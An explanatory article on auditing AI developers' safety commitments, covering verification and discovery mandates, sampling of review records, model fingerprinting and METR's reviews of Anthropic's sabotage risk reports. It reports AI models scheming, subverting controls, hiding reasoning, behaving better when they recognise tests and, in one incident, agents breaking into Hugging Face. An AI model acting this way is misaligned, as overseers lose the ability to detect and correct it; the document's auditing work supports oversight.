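# Auditing AI developers' safety commitments: verifying declared practices or searching for hidden violations

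## What a safety audit is and what an auditor can be told to do

In a safety audit of an AI developer, an outside party gathers evidence about how the company handles the dangers of its systems, assesses that evidence against stated criteria or questions, and reports a conclusion to other people. The developers discussed here, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier AI. These developers have made safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test, guard, limit or report on their systems. Some are voluntary, and the law requires others. A developer usually collects the main ones in a safety framework, a document listing the capabilities it would treat as dangerous and the safeguards each one triggers.

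*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published such frameworks by May 2025. People outside a company often cannot tell whether it follows its own framework, and neither can many people inside it. Homewood and colleagues say that board members, senior managers and employees with a limited view know less than the staff who carry out the framework.

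### The three parties

Audits take their form largely from accounting, where they involve three parties. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists them as the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. In an AI audit, the responsible party is the developer (the auditee), the practitioner is the auditor, and the users are whoever relies on the report, such as customers, governments, insurers or competing developers. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party, though this can be the company's board when the auditor examines its managers' work. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), an Australian text, formally defines the purpose of an audit as giving those users confidence.

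A developer that pays experts to find faults, and shows the results only to the engineers who asked for them, has bought advice rather than an audit. Some work has features of both. OpenAI took on four outside assessors in November 2026, and one of them, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and will help debug training runs. That work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

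People use the word "audit" loosely. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks against a company's voluntary promises, because "audit" tends to suggest a legal duty, a more formal process and greater certainty. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, uses "audit" more broadly. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, its paper on the subject, includes tests of AI systems among five kinds of audit.

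### Testing a model and auditing a company

Most outside scrutiny of AI so far has been model evaluation. Evaluators give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do or whether it misbehaves, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. The results apply to that system under those conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make such results informative outside the test settings.

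An audit can use evaluations as evidence, but its conclusion may be about the company's conduct. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for dangerous capabilities before its own staff use it. OpenAI states a similar rule in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to practical use by employees. If an outside evaluator tests one of the developer's models and finds it harmless, the developer may still have broken its promise, because staff may have used the model for a month before anyone tested it. The developer may also test a model on schedule, find a dangerous capability and give the model to staff anyway, without breaking its promise, because the promise required only a test.

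A good result for one model is also weak evidence about the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the mistake of treating part of a company as representative of the whole an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor can establish that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only employees can access.

### From a promise to a conclusion

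To judge the pre-use promise, an auditor first has to break it into claims, which are single statements that evidence can support or contradict, such as "the company finished testing this model before 3 March, when staff gained access". The auditor also needs criteria, the standards for calling a claim true or false. Here they would define which capabilities the test must cover and what counts as use by staff. Without a rule on whether a ten-minute trial by one engineer counts as use, two competent auditors can look at the same log and disagree. ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

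Some of the evidence will be representations, which are formal statements by the auditee that the auditor relies on without independent proof, such as a signed declaration that the list of models is complete. Representations save time, and every audit uses some, but a conclusion based on one is only as reliable as the honesty and knowledge of the person who signed it. Representations can also determine what an auditor may publish. Apollo Research is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and thezvi quotes its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. In the example, under these terms, the auditor would have to leave out an engineer's remark that her team had used a model before its test until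 the company confirmed it or the auditor found the access log.

An audit's assurance level is how much confidence readers should have in its conclusion, given the evidence. A report based mainly on the developer's own statements supports less confidence than one based on tests the auditors reran themselves, even if both reach the same conclusion.

### Two mandates

An auditor's mandate is the instruction that sets the task. Under a verification mandate, the auditor tests whether the developer's declared practices exist and whether its staff follow them. Under a discovery mandate, the auditor looks for violations or dangers that the developer has not declared and may not know about.

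Suppose the developer provides a list of fourteen models that its staff used during the year, with a test record for each. An auditor with a verification mandate checks whether each test happened, whether it took place before staff first used the model, and whether the tested model was the same one staff received. An auditor with a discovery mandate checks whether staff used any models that aren't on the list. The auditor can't determine this from the fourteen records and has to look elsewhere, for example in the logs of the computers that run models.

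The difference corresponds to two properties of a declaration, correctness and completeness. The list is correct if each of the fourteen tests took place as recorded, and complete if the developer left out nothing relevant. A correct list can still be incomplete, and the better the fourteen records look, the easier it is for a reader to forget about completeness. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the task of confirming that a company has disclosed all its relevant systems, training runs and governance processes. They regard it as the core difficulty of audits that aim at high confidence.

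The developer promised to test *every* model, so strictly speaking an auditor cannot verify the promise without ruling out an unlisted fifteenth model. In practice, whoever drafts the mandate can narrow the claim to "each model on the list has a valid test record", which an auditor can verify from the files. A reader who sees only the verdict "commitment met" cannot tell which claim the auditor checked.

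### Error, concealment and unknown danger

Undeclared problems have different causes, and a search that suits one may miss another.

The most ordinary cause of a violation is honest error. Developers keep many models at once, and Brundage and colleagues mention training snapshots, research models, preview builds for partners and versions for single customers. An employee might give colleagues access to one of these and forget to tell the testing team. Since nobody is hiding the model, it leaves traces in access logs, computing bills and the memories of the people who used it. The auditor can find it by talking to staff and comparing records that different teams keep for different purposes. Random sampling also helps, because an honest mistake is as likely to be sampled as anything else.

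Deliberate concealment defeats much of this checking. Employees who know that the company skipped a test on a model can delete a log, backdate a record or steer the auditor towards better-run teams. The auditor then needs evidence that those employees do not control, such as an unannounced inspection, a whistleblower's account, or a tally of the company's total computing power that would show any unexplained use. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at the lower assurance levels they propose may catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. An error can also become concealment during an audit, if a manager discovers an innocent omission and decides to keep quiet about it.

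A developer can test every model before use, record the results truthfully, and still miss a danger. Its logs won't show that danger, so an auditor has to produce new evidence, using different tests and people who doubt the company's picture of its own systems. One possible reason for such a miss is that models change their behaviour depending on whom they believe they are talking to, as researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported in August 2026. According to Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, answers tended to be more cautious when the model took its user for an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but a developer whose staff run all the tests could still get a somewhat flattering picture without any dishonesty.

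A danger of this last kind can exist without breaking any promise, so an instruction to "look for violations" would not cover it unless the mandate also mentions dangers.

### A range with many names

Verification and discovery are the two ends of a range, which authors divide up differently. Homewood and colleagues' "compliance review" assesses whether a company follows its framework, and lies towards the verification end. They distinguish it from an "adequacy review", which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risk. Adequacy is a separate question from whether anything is missing from the record. An auditor could find all fifteen models, confirm all fifteen tests and still think the test too weak.

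Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third parties verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The evaluation covers the organisation as well as its models. They include it because verification achieves little when a company claims little, for example only that it thought about safety before deployment. Comparing practices with standards means the auditor is not limited to what the developer chose to promise, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to search for an unlisted model. Even so, their sample conclusions cover both declared practices and hidden violations. In one, the auditors confirm that a company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. In another, they have watched all major training runs continuously and used records of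 computing power to confirm that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size.

Developers' own commitments to outside scrutiny varied just as much in late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares several of them. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, promised annual external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that a pre-use test took place without judging whether the test was any good. OpenAI promised outside stress tests of its safeguards but no audit of whether it followed its framework.

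A single mandate can be read as an instruction either to verify a claim or to search for violations. OpenAI's announcement gives Apollo Research four claims to assess, one of which is that models have not attempted "subversion" (working covertly against the developer's intentions) during internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the same item as an open question about whether subversion occurs during internal deployment. No document could prove that models have not attempted subversion, so an auditor can support the claim only by searching for attempts, and a more thorough search gives stronger support.

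### Why the choice became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other admissions followed, and when California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A check of declared practices alone could easily have missed behaviour that the developer had not foreseen. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, though Krywko notes that no standard for a rigorous audit existed at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" that same month, and by the end of the month six companies had signed a White House accord that includes work with an external auditor or evaluator.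 The four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November disappointed many safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained of "very narrow scopes" in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo Research and OpenAI were arguing in public over how much of the training process the assessment covered.

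## Turning a safety commitment into claims an auditor can test

A safety commitment is often a sentence or two long and seldom contains everything an auditor needs. One example is OpenAI's rule that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to practical use. Before testing a commitment, the auditor has to settle who must do what, to which systems and by when, what record the work should leave, and what would count as failure.

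The auditor would first ask who carries out the review and who can approve the model. If the team that built the model can also approve it, the review may be little more than a formality. The auditor also has to know what counts as a model, because someone must decide whether an approved model needs another review after engineers train it for another week.

The deadline is harder to define because research and practical use overlap. A researcher who asks an unreviewed model to debug the code for her experiment is both studying the model and using it for work. One solution is to set the deadline at the first use by anyone outside the team that trained the model, since the auditor could find that date in an access log. The record could be a signed decision that identifies the exact version. A pass is meaningful only if some result would lead the reviewers to refuse approval, so the auditor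 needs that result in writing before looking at any reviews.

### Four kinds of claim

The safety review is a control, which Homewood and colleagues define as a policy, process or technical measure that modifies risk. An auditor can make four different claims about a control:

- It exists.
- It is well designed, meaning that it would deal with the risk if staff followed it.
- It operated throughout the period under audit.
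- It achieved its purpose.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. A written procedure shows that OpenAI has one, but it might test only for help with biological weapons and miss a model that is good at breaking into computers. Staff may skip a well-designed review in the rush before a launch. They may also carry it out every time and still approve a dangerous model, because the model behaves better in tests than in actual use. A good outcome does not establish the earlier claims either. A year without incidents may mean that the reviews worked, or that the company trained nothing dangerous that year.

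In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, the company's objective is that its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, remains accurate after a model's release. The reviewer marks "yes" or "no" for each of five supporting controls: two designated monitors, an escalation protocol for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of possible threats, and a meeting after each release. Five yeses would show that the company had set all this up, but not that the safety case had stayed accurate, since the monitors might never have opened it. To check its accuracy, the reviewer would have to compare its statements with what the model had done since release.

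Some audits mainly assess whether a safety practice is well designed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. Transluce wants to know how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose). OpenAI could run every test on schedule and still do badly in such a review.

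OpenAI's rule on internal use could become the following six claims, here for an audit covering one calendar year.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written procedure names the reviewers and the results a model must achieve | Exists | The procedure, with proof that it was in force on 1 January | No procedure, or one that staff wrote after the first review |
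| The review covers every danger in the safety framework and every route by which a model can reach employees | Well designed | A comparison of the tests with the framework, a map of internal access systems, expert judgement | A danger with no test, or a route that bypasses the review |
| Every model in practical use had a review of that same version | Operated | Model identifiers in the review records and the access logs | An identifier in the logs with no matching review |
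| Each review ended before practical use began | Operated | Timestamps on approvals and first uses | A use that predates the approval |
| No model that failed its review went into practical use | Operated | Records of failed reviews, later access permissions | Employees using a model after it failed |
| The reviews kept dangerous models out of practical use | Achieved its purpose | New tests of approved models by outside experts, incident records | An approved model with a danger that the review should have caught |

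An auditor can compare timestamps without knowing anything about AI, but needs a great deal of expertise to judge whether the reviews kept dangerous models out. Even good outside experts may miss dangers that the company's reviewers missed. An auditor who reports only that "the company followed its review procedure" has usually tested the three claims about operation.

### Suitable criteria and empty words

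ICAEW's five tests for suitable criteria include relevance and completeness. Criteria are relevant if they help the report's users make a decision. For someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's promise, the date of a review is relevant, but the length of the review document is not. Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could change the users' decision. Criteria that cover the date of a review but omit which version the reviewers tested would be incomplete.

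Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them to the same evidence reach much the same result. They are neutral if they do not bias the result in either direction. Neutrality is most at risk when the auditee helps write the criteria, for example by defining "practical use" as use by more than 500 employees. Criteria are understandable if readers can tell from the report what the auditor counted as a failure.

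Many safety commitments would fail the reliability test because of a single word, such as "adequate", "appropriate", "reasonable", "timely" or "significant". An auditor cannot test whether a commitment like this has been met until someone supplies a standard for the word. Instead of promising "adequate" safeguards, a company could claim that its safeguards withstood forty hours of attack by a specialist team, although auditors might still disagree about whether forty hours was enough.

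"May" and "expect" are worse, because a developer can't break a promise worded this way. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 policy, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would comply whether it consulted ten experts or none. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially", which is a forecast. OpenAI called the risk thresholds in its first safety framework, from 2023, "speculative".

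Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments, which name the condition that triggers an action. Anthropic's sentence might become: "If our testers disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, we will obtain written opinions from two outside experts before deciding." An auditor can look for such disagreements and check whether the company obtained both opinions before deciding. When a commitment is less precise, they note, reviewers might have to report that they cannot determine compliance. That result is more useful than a pass because the company learns which sentence to rewrite.

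Precision has drawbacks, though. Homewood and colleagues warn that rigid controls can make it harder for a company to respond to new risks. A developer may also write "appropriate" because it does not yet know which measure is right. It could still promise to decide by a certain date, record its reasons and name the person responsible, all of which an auditor can check.

### How Homewood and colleagues would run a review

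Homewood and colleagues offer three ways to review a company against its safety framework. The reviewer can grade each commitment as written, which takes few resources and is easy for outsiders to follow but leaves a lot to interpretation. Alternatively, the company, or a firm it hires, can translate the commitments into objectives and controls, and the reviewer tests a random selection of the controls. Finally, the reviewer can grade the maturity of each process on a five-level scale. For a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, the bottom level is little or no forecasting, and the top level is forecasts as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, with scores that the reviewer can recalculate. Homewood and colleagues think such a scale probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, since compliance requires only one level.

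The researchers compare six types of reviewer. They rate the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling secrets, but low on knowledge of AI. Evaluation firms such as Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, know AI well but had no experience of compliance reviews. Consulting firms, specialist AI auditors, security auditors and law firms each have gaps too. Law firms are good at interviews, and in many jurisdictions legal privilege can protect their findings from disclosure, which serves the company better than the public. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they support a sensible recommendation to combine an accounting firm with AI specialists.

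The reviewer's information falls into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and meetings, show how people work from day to day. Technical sources include system logs and tests of the models. These tiers fit the four kinds of claim fairly well. An organisation chart can show that a company has a safety officer, but an auditor needs logs or interviews to learn whether she reviewed anything, and probably needs to test models to learn whether her reviews helped.

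The company's disclosure options range from saying nothing to publishing a detailed report with planned follow-up actions. Homewood and colleagues combine all these options into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Information | Structural only | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four tiers |
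| Yardstick | The framework's own wording | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| Delays after bad findings | None | Some, until the company complies in a few key areas | Some, until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

Outsiders would learn very little from the minimalist package. A developer could announce that a well-known accounting firm had reviewed its compliance, keep the conclusions private and change nothing. The reviewer would have seen mostly documents about what the company intends to do, and Homewood and colleagues concede that these may not reveal gaps in compliance. They defend the package as feasible for a leading company's first review. The comprehensive package is much stronger, although the company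 still decides in advance which areas count as "key" and may act only on the findings it agrees with.

The paper's evidence comes from research on audits in other industries, so it is uncertain how well these packages would work inside an AI developer. The four pilots that OpenAI announced in November 2026 will not resolve this uncertainty because, as thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

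### Claims about what models do

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is mostly about the conduct of models rather than staff. Its four claims come from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Scheming is when an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Because people use the word for several different things, Apollo narrowed its question to whether models ever attempt to subvert their own or their successors' "alignment and control mechanisms", roughly the training that shapes a model's aims and the safeguards that restrain it. Apollo holds that a developer can safely continue only if it can confidently make these four claims:

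- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
- No model ever attempted subversion during internal deployment.
- Subversive reasoning "would be detected".

OpenAI worded two of the claims differently in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which thezvi quotes. It wrote that evaluations "do not elicit" subversion and that the reasoning behind it would be "detectable". Both changes make the claims easier to satisfy. A model may have a propensity for subversion that appears only in situations nobody tested, and its reasoning can be detectable in a log that nobody reads. Apollo Research also used "elicit" and "detectable" when it announced the pilot, so the two parties apparently agreed on the narrower wording.

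The claims also depend on one another. If OpenAI's monitors would miss subversive reasoning, a year without a recorded attempt is weak evidence that no model made one. An auditor should therefore test the monitors before relying on the lack of recorded attempts, for example by planting examples of subversion and counting how many the monitors catch. The claim about evaluations has a similar weakness. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, so good behaviour in a test may partly reflect the model recognising that it was being tested.

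Even a claim about models needs a defined scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That part was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more, Infobae reports. If the scope did stay that narrow, Apollo could at most conclude that this part of the model's training did not incentivise subversion, and could not extend that conclusion to OpenAI's training in general.

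### Whether it is too early to verify anything

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims about the risk that humanity loses control of AI. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She says AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about this risk, and what they do say is too vague to prove or disprove. She also considers the science immature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and when a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, outsiders can hardly tell whether it has simply learned in training to game the benchmark. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor could confirm every claim and still leave large risks unexamined.

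She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence by forming hypotheses about risk and finding creative ways to test them. She also wants them to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other companies can copy what works and outside scientists can judge the investigators. She accepts that there are limits to what they can publish. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on methods but left out the team's prompts and code.

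Auditors can already check procedural claims, such as whether a review ended before employees started using a model, without a science of how models scheme. Some recent promises are even easier to check. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had created a 14-day interval before its staff can use newly trained frontier models for research. Once the end of training is defined, an auditor needs only two dates for each model, when training ended and when staff first used the model for research.

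This reply works for claims that a control exists and that it operated. Cotra does not deny this, and she calls auditing safety policies a valuable role. She also says that some prerequisites for safety standards are missing, including knowledge of what companies currently do about the risk. Audits could help supply that knowledge, but only if auditors published a description of the controls along with the verdict.

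The reply is weaker for claims about design, where the auditor needs some accepted view of what a good review contains, and it barely applies to claims about purpose. A 14-day wait might give testers time to find a dangerous tendency, but they might spend it running the wrong tests. Developers may also come to prefer promises about dates and signatures because audits of those are easy to pass. An auditor who reports many such passes could leave readers more confident that the danger is under control than the evidence justifies.

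Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days after Cotra's essay, proposes assessments that verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Its four claims partly answer her complaint about structure, since they are specific and evidence could contradict any of them, but her doubts about method remain. Clean logs cannot prove that no model ever attempted subversion, so an auditor does better to report what the team searched, what it found and how likely it was to notice a real attempt than to answer only "true" or "false".

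### When the framework changes during the audit

Companies also rewrite their commitments while auditors are working. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

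An audit of Anthropic for the whole of 2026 would therefore need two sets of criteria, one for each policy. If a developer with the same two policies had kept working on a model in January, knowing that its safeguards were inadequate, it would have broken the commitment in force at the time. An auditor who arrived in December and used only the current policy might find nothing wrong.

To avoid this, the auditor can put a version and a date into every claim and judge each decision by the text in force when it was made. The auditor should also examine any change to the text, including who approved it and whether the company followed its own rules for amendments. The timing matters too, because announcing a change months ahead is very different from rewriting a rule the day after breaking it.

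Even if an auditor judges each decision by the right version of the framework, a company could be found compliant two years in a row while its standards fell, because a weaker promise is easier to keep. An adequacy review would assess whether the new framework is good enough, but an auditor who checks only compliance can still print the old and new wording next to the verdict.

If a new rule like Anthropic's 14-day interval starts late in the year, the auditor may have only one or two models to check, or none. The report should state how many models there were to check.

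## Verifying that declared practices are followed

Suppose a developer promises to review the safety of every model version before its first practical use, or launch. Its register lists 400 launches for 2026, a high number because it includes retrained snapshots and builds for single customers. The auditor has to find out whether the reviews took place, covered the right versions and came before launch.

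### Period, population and materiality

The auditor first fixes the period and the population, meaning all the events the conclusion will cover. Here the period is the calendar year and the population is the 400 launches in the register. If the auditor leaves either open, the company can move an awkward December launch into next year's audit.

Setting an audit's boundaries tells readers what its conclusion applies to, but those boundaries may exclude what readers most want to know. Anthropic published its second risk report, an account of the dangers its models pose, in August 2026. The report covered events only up to 15 July, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, so its verdict on those models left out almost four months of events before its publication.

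The evidence also has to be spread across the whole period, because a control can lapse and then start working again. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the same document, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous content. An auditor who tested the filter only on a day when it was working would have missed the gap.

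Next the auditor sets materiality, the size or seriousness at which a violation would change a reader's decision. For the invented developer, a missing signature on a review that clearly took place is probably immaterial, while a single launch of a highly capable model without any review is material. Counting violations would rank thirty missing signatures above that launch. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has a workable scale for objections to a company's argument. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion, a significant issue adds real uncertainty without changing it, and a critical issue probably changes it.

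Materiality lets the auditor spend time on the issues that matter most. But if the auditor sets the threshold after seeing the results, there will be pressure to put it just above whatever turned up. Another weakness of METR's scale is that it measures everything against one headline conclusion, so a report can contain a dozen significant issues and still end in agreement.

### Tracing one case

Before drawing a sample, the auditor follows one launch from the end of training to the first practical use. The auditor establishes who asked for the review, which tests the reviewers ran, who signed the approval, and who then gave employees access. At each step, the auditor asks to see the record and finds out who could have altered it.

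The auditor may find that the process works differently in practice from the written procedure. For example, the engineer who grants access might also type in the approval date. In that case the date is weak evidence, and the auditor should use the access system's own timestamps for the rest of the audit.

The auditor should choose which case to trace, preferably a rushed launch, because the company will pick a tidy case that can mislead. Even then, one successful trace shows only that the process can work.

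### Sampling the records

To learn how often it works, the auditor draws records at random. Let *p* be the share of records that contain a breach. The chance that one random record is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the breach rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. By convention, auditors can treat a rate as excluded at 95% confidence when it would produce a clean sample no more than 5% of the time. The boundary is therefore:

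(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a breach rate of 5%, *n* is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 clean records. A rate of 1% requires 299 (*n* = 298.1).

| Clean records, with no breach found | Breach rate excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% or more |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 149 | 2% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |

Dividing three by the number of records gives a quick approximation. The formula assumes a very large population, so it is slightly cautious for a small one. In a register of 400, for instance, 211 clean records are enough to exclude a rate of 1%.

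The 95% means that if the true breach rate were 5%, a sample of 59 would contain no breaches slightly less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the company is compliant. Finding no breaches in 59 records also does not rule out a rate of 4%, which for this developer would be 16 launches. That may be tolerable for late paperwork, but hardly for giving employees a model that can break into computers. The auditor would do better to check every launch of the most capable models and sample only the rest.

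Breaches may also cluster. Suppose one research team made 20 of the 400 launches and skipped the review for ten of them, while everyone else complied. A random sample of 59 would miss all ten about one time in five. If the auditor suspects that teams differ, they need to sample each team separately.

The most serious limit is that the sample comes only from the register. Suppose staff launched ten more models and never recorded them. The developer then broke its promise in 2.4% of its 410 launches, but an auditor could not detect any of those ten from the 59 clean records in the sample, or even from all 400 in the register. Tests for missing records have to start from evidence outside the register.

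### Repeating the developer's tests

A record can be complete and filed on time but still contain a wrong result. The auditor therefore reruns a random sample of the developer's tests, using the same model version, prompts and settings. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor and developer should agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a discrepancy.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes a case where this could have helped. Anthropic had published results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR therefore worried slightly less about that ability, but it also became a little more inclined to expect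 uncaught problems in the other experiments.

Repeating a test catches errors in how it was run and scored, but not flaws in its design. For example, a model that behaved well because it recognised the test will probably behave well again.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

The auditor must also confirm that people are using the model version that the reviewers tested. A simple method is to compute a short code, called a digital fingerprint, from the model's files on the servers and compare it with the one in the test record. Matching fingerprints show that the files are identical, but not which files a server used to answer a customer or whether the company changed the instructions or filters around the model after the test.

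Even the first comparison is impossible from outside the company. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users cannot check which model answered them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that outside evaluators have the same difficulty confirming that the model they tested is the one customers get.

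FlashProve, a possible solution that Anthropic built with academic and industry collaborators, lets a provider commit to a particular set of model weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and then attach to a reply a cryptographic proof that those weights produced it. Help Net Security reports that, in a test on a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (fragments of text) took about 17 seconds. Producing proofs is much more demanding, with an overhead of about 72 times the normal computation, and about 94 times under the heaviest load.

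Proving every reply would be too expensive, but an auditor might ask for proofs of a random sample. Proofs for one reply in a thousand would add roughly 7% to the computing bill. FlashProve is still a prototype, and its developers do not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the working code match one another. The auditor would also need a proof from the safety tests, tied to the same weights, because proofs of deployed replies can identify the model without showing that it was tested.

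### Interviewing staff and resolving exceptions

Interviews with the people who ran the reviews can reveal what the files leave out, such as whether a reviewer ever felt free to refuse a launch. The auditor should choose the interviewees and talk to them before they see the company's official answers. It helps to ask interviewees to show how they did the last review, because a demonstration is harder to rehearse than a description of the policy. Interviews fail when employees fear for their jobs or have agreed on a story, and even honest people misremember dates.

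By this point the auditor will probably have some exceptions, which are records that do not fit the claim. Suppose one of the 59 sampled approvals is dated two days after employees began using the model. The company explains that the reviewer approved the launch on time but filled in the form late. The auditor should accept this only with evidence from the time, such as an email announcing the approval. If such evidence exists, the exception is a record-keeping error. Otherwise it is a breach, and the auditor needs to find out whether its cause could have affected other launches.

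If an auditor finds one breach in a sample of 59, they can exclude only breach rates above about 8%. To exclude a 5% rate despite one breach, they would have had to plan a sample of 93. An auditor who starts with 59 and extends the sample to 93 only after finding a breach will pass a developer with a 5% breach rate about 7.5% of the time, rather than the intended 5% of the time.

Questioning only the exceptions also biases the audit toward finding compliance, because a good explanation can clear an apparent breach, but nobody checks whether the records that seemed fine hide others. The auditor should examine a few of those records just as closely.

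### METR's 2025 pilot

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the main published examples of outsiders testing a frontier developer's claims in detail. METR examined an argument about risk, whereas the procedure above examines a register of events. None of the three reviews below reports sampling records at random or rerunning the company's tests.

The pilot began in August 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. The report defined sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR had to judge whether the argument held for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 across nine routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

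METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the company knew of nothing else about the model that researchers would consider essential for estimating its most dangerous abilities. METR could not publish any of Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

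The checklist proved useful because METR followed up on the answers. Anthropic had initially indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had lied, and METR later attributed the wrong answer to miscommunication inside the company.

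METR agreed that the risk was very low, but kept three significant objections:

- The model might pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing any reasoning about them.
- It might recognise tests without showing that it had.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, including the sabotage of safety research.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, but the final version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime.

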